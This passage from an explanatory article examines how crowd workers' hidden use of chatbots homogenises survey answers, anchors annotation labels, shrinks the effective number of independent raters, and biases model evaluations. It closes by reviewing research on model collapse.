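The range of 5% to 25% for vendor writing therefore amounts to assuming that at most about a quarter of accounts are of this kind. This assumption affects the result more than any other. For example, doubling the rate among ordinary contractors to 10% adds less than 5 points in any row where some accounts resemble MTurk's.

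There is little evidence on how common fraudulent accounts are. One dealer told AlgorithmWatch's reporters that he received ten fraudulent Outlier accounts a day, which would be about 3,650 a year. That is 0.4% of Outlier's 900,000 registered experts, but it would be 7% of active accounts if only 50,000 were active and every account he sold stayed open. The true share could be lower, because he had an obvious reason to exaggerate his stock, or higher, because he was not the only dealer.

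MTurk's closure could raise this share elsewhere, because people who ran several accounts there have lost that income and some will try to register with other platforms and vendors. Under the table's assumptions, each additional 1% of accounts they open would raise the submission-level rate by about three-quarters of a percentage point.

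## What does this use do to the data and to models trained on it?

Language models tend to make workers' answers more thorough but also more alike. Both effects appear in the medical summaries that Veselovsky and colleagues collected on Prolific in 2023. Summaries that their classifier attributed to a model kept 40.1% of the keywords carrying an abstract's essential information, compared with 31.2% for human ones. In the 2019 experiment that supplied the task, this measure closely matched people's judgements of quality, so the model-written summaries were probably better. But they also scored 45.6% on a measure of similarity between texts, compared with 27.1% for human summaries.

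A client who only needs a good summary might accept that tradeoff, but it would have ruined the 2019 experiment on what people leave out.

### What changes in survey answers

Xu and Malkin found a similar pattern when they asked how drone operators should handle people's data. The typical answer from a suspected model user had 31 words and covered four themes, compared with 12 words and one theme for everyone else. But the suspected users' answers were more alike in meaning and shared more of their words than the other answers. A researcher who reads many of them therefore learns less than their length suggests.

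The answers also differed in substance. Suspected model users asked for their data to be deleted 11.1% of the time, compared with 29.6% for other participants. If 5% of a sample resembles the suspected users, the overall figure falls only slightly, from 29.6% to 28.7%. If 84% does, as on MTurk, it falls to 14.1%, and demand for deletion appears about half as high.

The suspected language model users also gave different multiple-choice answers, though careless clicking may explain that. For example, they were more comfortable with companies combining their data across several encounters and less supportive of strict rules on its use. A privacy researcher who kept these answers would underestimate how much people mind drones.

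To avoid having to guess who had used a model, Zhang and colleagues compared human answers from three studies that predate ChatGPT with answers they generated with language models. The models' answers were more uniform and more positive, particularly when they described social groups. According to Zulkey, people wrote more concretely and emotionally than the models did, and used more dehumanising language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans. A study of prejudice that contained many model-written answers would therefore underestimate it.

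This comparison shows what would happen if participants fully delegated their answers. Many users on Prolific say they only want help expressing themselves, which should do less damage. Janet Xu, one of the researchers, told Zulkey that she worries less about people using a model to sharpen an opinion they already hold than about people borrowing its description of what others think. She did not believe that use was common enough to call for corrections to published studies.

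Questions about personal experience have a further problem because, as *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) warns, a model can write a coherent and emotionally plausible story about something that never happened. If a survey asks programmers to describe a difficult moment at work, such a story contains none of the respondent's experience, even in distorted form.

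Polishing mostly preserves the content but makes the style more uniform. Zhivar Sourati and colleagues had three older models rewrite thousands of texts that people had written. The rewriting reduced the variation in how complex the writing was by 21% to 50%, according to Nature Asia, but in 87% of cases the original and the new version scored above 0.95 for similarity of meaning. The high similarity is reassuring for a client who wants opinions, though a rewrite can score high and still lose some nuance. The loss of variation is a problem for a researcher who studies personality or mental health through the way people write.

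Using different chatbots does not restore the lost variety. PsyPost's *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* describes an experiment in which individual models did about as well as the average person on creative tasks, or slightly better, but answers from different models were much more alike than answers from different people.

### Labels that follow a model's suggestions

Workers who review a model's labels tend to accept them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which Prolific workers labelled 200 quotations from community discussions in New York about Covid and vaccines. Five workers labelled each quotation, choosing from 20 labels such as "Basing decisions on data". Some worked unaided, while others saw GPT-4's suggested labels.

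For 40% of GPT-4's labels, a majority of the five workers chose the same label without seeing GPT-4's suggestions. That share rose to between 81% and 87% when workers could see the suggestions, depending on how the page displayed them. All five workers agreed with GPT-4 on 8% of its labels without seeing the suggestions and on 38% when the page highlighted them in advance.

The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude from the labels. Unaided workers found 4 of the 200 quotations that mentioned basing vaccine decisions on data, making this the rarest personal motive for vaccination. Workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text found 19, making it tied for the second most common.

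Expertise does not seem to prevent this. *The LLM Effect* (2024) reports that expert annotators' agreement with a model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% once they saw its suggestions. In both experiments the researchers supplied the suggestions openly, so the results may not apply exactly to workers who secretly consult a chatbot. If anything, those workers are more likely to follow its answers, because they chose to ask for them.

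### How copying reduces the value of extra raters

The value of extra raters depends on how independent their errors are. Suppose that *n* raters make errors of the same typical size, with variance *σ*², and that any two raters' errors have a correlation of *r*. The variance of their average error is

(*σ*² / *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

With independent raters, *r* is zero and the variance is just *σ*² / *n*. With correlated raters it is larger, and the panel is only as precise as a smaller group of independent raters would be. The size of that smaller group is

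**effective number of raters = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)**

As the client hires more raters, this number approaches 1 / *r* and never exceeds it.

Suppose that a share *q* of raters copy their answers from one chatbot, while the rest make independent errors of the same size. The probability that two randomly chosen raters both copy is about *q*². Their errors are then identical, so their correlation is 1, while the correlation for every other pair is 0. The average correlation *r* is therefore about *q*². If 30% copy, *r* is 0.09 and five raters are equivalent to 5 / 1.36, or about 3.7, independent raters. If 80% copy, *r* is 0.64 and five raters are equivalent to about 1.4.

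The table adds the effect on a simple task with two options, where every rater, and the chatbot, is right 70% of the time:

| Raters who copy | Effective number of five raters | Limit for any number of raters | Two raters agree | Majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | None | 58% | 84% |
| 5% | 5.0 | 400 | 58% | 84% |
| 30% | 3.7 | 11 | 62% | 80% |
| 80% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 85% | 71% |

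If 5% of raters copy, a plausible rate on a well-screened platform, it does almost no harm here. If 30% copy, a panel of five loses a moderate amount of precision, but a client who hires 100 raters for a very precise answer gets the precision of about 10.

The last two columns show that copying makes raters agree more often but also makes the majority wrong more often, while no individual rater becomes more accurate. Clients commonly treat high agreement as a sign of good data, so a client who compared these four datasets by agreement alone would prefer the worst one.

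Language model use is also unfair to honest workers. If three of five raters copy the same wrong answer from a model, a client who scores workers against the majority will mark down the two who were right.

These calculations assume that honest raters err independently, which is too optimistic. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates that ten human labels on a language task are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, since some items mislead most people. That corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16 between raters' errors, even when no rater uses a chatbot.

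The calculations also assume that all the copiers use the same chatbot. This is too pessimistic, though different models often make the same errors. Kohli had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth only 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The three pairs with the most similar errors each consisted of models from different developers.

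Some of Kohli's sentences were ambiguous, so a "wrong" answer may just be one that most people disagreed with. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 votes. They were worth 2.0 votes on a test of choosing the better of two answers, work that AI companies buy from contractors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found somewhat less overlap on the same benchmark, where ten freely downloadable models were worth 3.5 votes.

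If copiers use different chatbots whose errors correlate at 0.39, the average correlation among all raters falls to about 0.39 × *q*², where *q* is the share of raters who copy. When 80% copy, five raters provide as much information as 2.5 independent raters, compared with 1.4 if all copiers use the same chatbot. The client still gets only half the independent ratings it paid for, and adding more raters can't raise the total above the equivalent of 4 independent ones.

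### When the copied model resembles the one being judged

A chatbot's errors distort an evaluation most when the model being tested makes the same errors. Suppose an AI company has contractors mark 100 answers from its new model, of which 80 are right. A careful contractor marks those 80 as right and the other 20 as wrong. A chatbot that shares 12 of the model's 20 mistakes marks 92 answers as right. If 30% of the marks come from the chatbot, the model's measured accuracy is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 92, or 83.6%.

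A competing model, built differently, gets 82 answers right and shares only 4 of its 18 mistakes with the chatbot. Its measured accuracy is 0.7 × 82 + 0.3 × 86, or 83.2%, which puts it behind the worse model. Testing both models on ten thousand questions would not correct this, because a larger sample reduces chance errors but not bias.

Having several contractors mark each answer helps, as long as most of them work honestly. If five contractors mark each answer and 30% of contractors copy the chatbot, at least three of the five will have copied it on about 16% of answers. Assuming that honest contractors catch all the mistakes the copiers share, a majority vote lets through about 16% of those mistakes, compared with 30% for a single contractor. If 80% copy, a majority vote lets through about 94%, compared with 80% for a single contractor.

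The experiment by Schroeder and colleagues shows a bias of this kind in real data. They graded GPT-4's labels against workers' labels using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed labels and wrong ones. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against labels from unaided workers and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. The average for Llama, a model from Meta, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the workers had seen Llama's suggestions.

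The suggestions may have improved the workers' labels, which would make the higher scores partly deserved, but this can't easily explain the whole increase. The two models' own labels differed considerably (Llama scored only 0.62 when GPT-4's labels were the answer key), and the workers' labels moved towards those of whichever model they had been shown. Llama's 0.62 is also well above the 0.44 it scored against unaided workers' labels, so a model can gain from an answer key written by a different company's model.

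In training, the same bias would lead the developer to reward the new model for the mistakes that it shares with the chatbot.

### When assistance improves the work

Some contractors do better work with a model's help, and on factual tasks even outright copying can produce better labels. In the table above, the majority vote of five honest workers is right 84% of the time. If all five instead copy a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, their answers are no longer independent, but the majority vote is also right 90% of the time.

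One good source of labels can be worth more than several mediocre ones, and a language model can be a good source. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found that models and expert annotators produced annotations of comparable quality when judging whether texts were consistent. In one of Kohli's tests, the best single model was right 84.2% of the time, while a majority vote of all nine was right 77.7% of the time.

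The client still has a legitimate complaint. If it knew the labels came from a chatbot, it could get them from the chatbot directly and spend the rest of its budget on questions that chatbots get wrong.

A chatbot's help seems most valuable when the worker judges the answer first. Suppose a contractor finds 80% of the factual errors in an answer, then asks a chatbot what she missed. If it points out half of the remaining errors and she can recognise its false alarms, she finds 90% in total. The benefit shrinks if the chatbot resembles the model that wrote the answer, because it will tend to overlook that model's errors.

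Schroeder and colleagues found that workers who saw suggestions felt more confident and did about as well as others on questions that tested their understanding of the task. They did not work faster. Workers with GPT-4's suggestions spent 66 to 79 seconds on each quotation, compared with 54 seconds for unaided workers, although part of the extra time was spent rating the suggestions.

### Does model-written data make models collapse?

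Researchers have warned that AI models could get worse if each generation is trained on the output of the last, a process called model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes an early stage, in which a model loses rare material, and a late stage, in which it produces only a narrow range of outputs.

The mechanism is easiest to see in a model that only records how often each sentence occurs. If one in 1,000 sentences that people write is a particular sentence, there is a 37% chance that it will be missing from 1,000 sentences the model generates. If it is missing, a new model trained only on that output will never produce it, and neither will any later model trained the same way. Other sentences disappear in the same way until only one remains. *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) shows mathematically that this kind of loss occurs across a broad class of simple statistical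 models when developers fit them with standard methods and no outside data.

Critics reply that developers don't throw away their human data after each generation of models. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) shows that in a simple class of models, errors grow without limit if model output replaces the earlier data, but stay below a fixed ceiling if the output is added to that data. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) stresses that the ceiling holds even if the human share of the data shrinks towards zero as model output accumulates.

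*Context Collapse* cites a proof that appears to show the opposite, that a model can stop improving when as little as 0.1% of its training data is model-written. The two results are compatible because they define collapse differently. A model's errors can stay below a ceiling, as the critics say, even when more data no longer reduces them.

Several works from 2026 claim that a small amount of human data has a large effect. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that even 1% of real data changes the outcome qualitatively. A King's College London press release about work by Jangjoo and colleagues, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), makes the strongest claim, that a single data point from the outside world prevented collapse "in all cases" in the models they studied.

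Jangjoo and colleagues are more cautious in their preprint, writing that one point "may" be enough and that the result depends on the details of the model. Their procedure also adds a new point in every round of training. Avoiding collapse doesn't make the model accurate, because its settings keep fluctuating around the right values instead of getting stuck at an extreme. The team has not yet tested the idea on large neural networks, which work very differently.

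Other recent work suggests that more human data is needed, or that the amount depends on the task. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) derives a minimum ratio of human to model-written data for stable training. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that the safe share of model-written data varies by task.

Contractors who use chatbots are unlikely to cause runaway model collapse on their own. They produce a mixture of human and model-written data, which is less harmful than model-written data alone. Even if a model wrote a quarter of their submissions, people would have written the rest, and developers have other human text as well.

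Chatbot text submitted as human work could weaken the usual protection against the harm from training on model-written text. That protection, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is to keep real human data in the mix. If a developer thinks that 20% of its training data is human, but a chatbot secretly wrote a quarter of that part, only 15% is human. The developer cannot filter out the other 5% by source, because it is labelled as human-written. The textbook also cites evidence that training on model-written text from only a few sources makes a model more fragile, and contractors probably favour the same few popular chatbots.

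No public evidence seems to tie a fault in any released model to contractors' use of chatbots. Such a link would be hard to establish from outside, because a new model that is wordy or repeats another chatbot's mistakes may have learned to do so from web pages or from model-written data that its developer deliberately chose.
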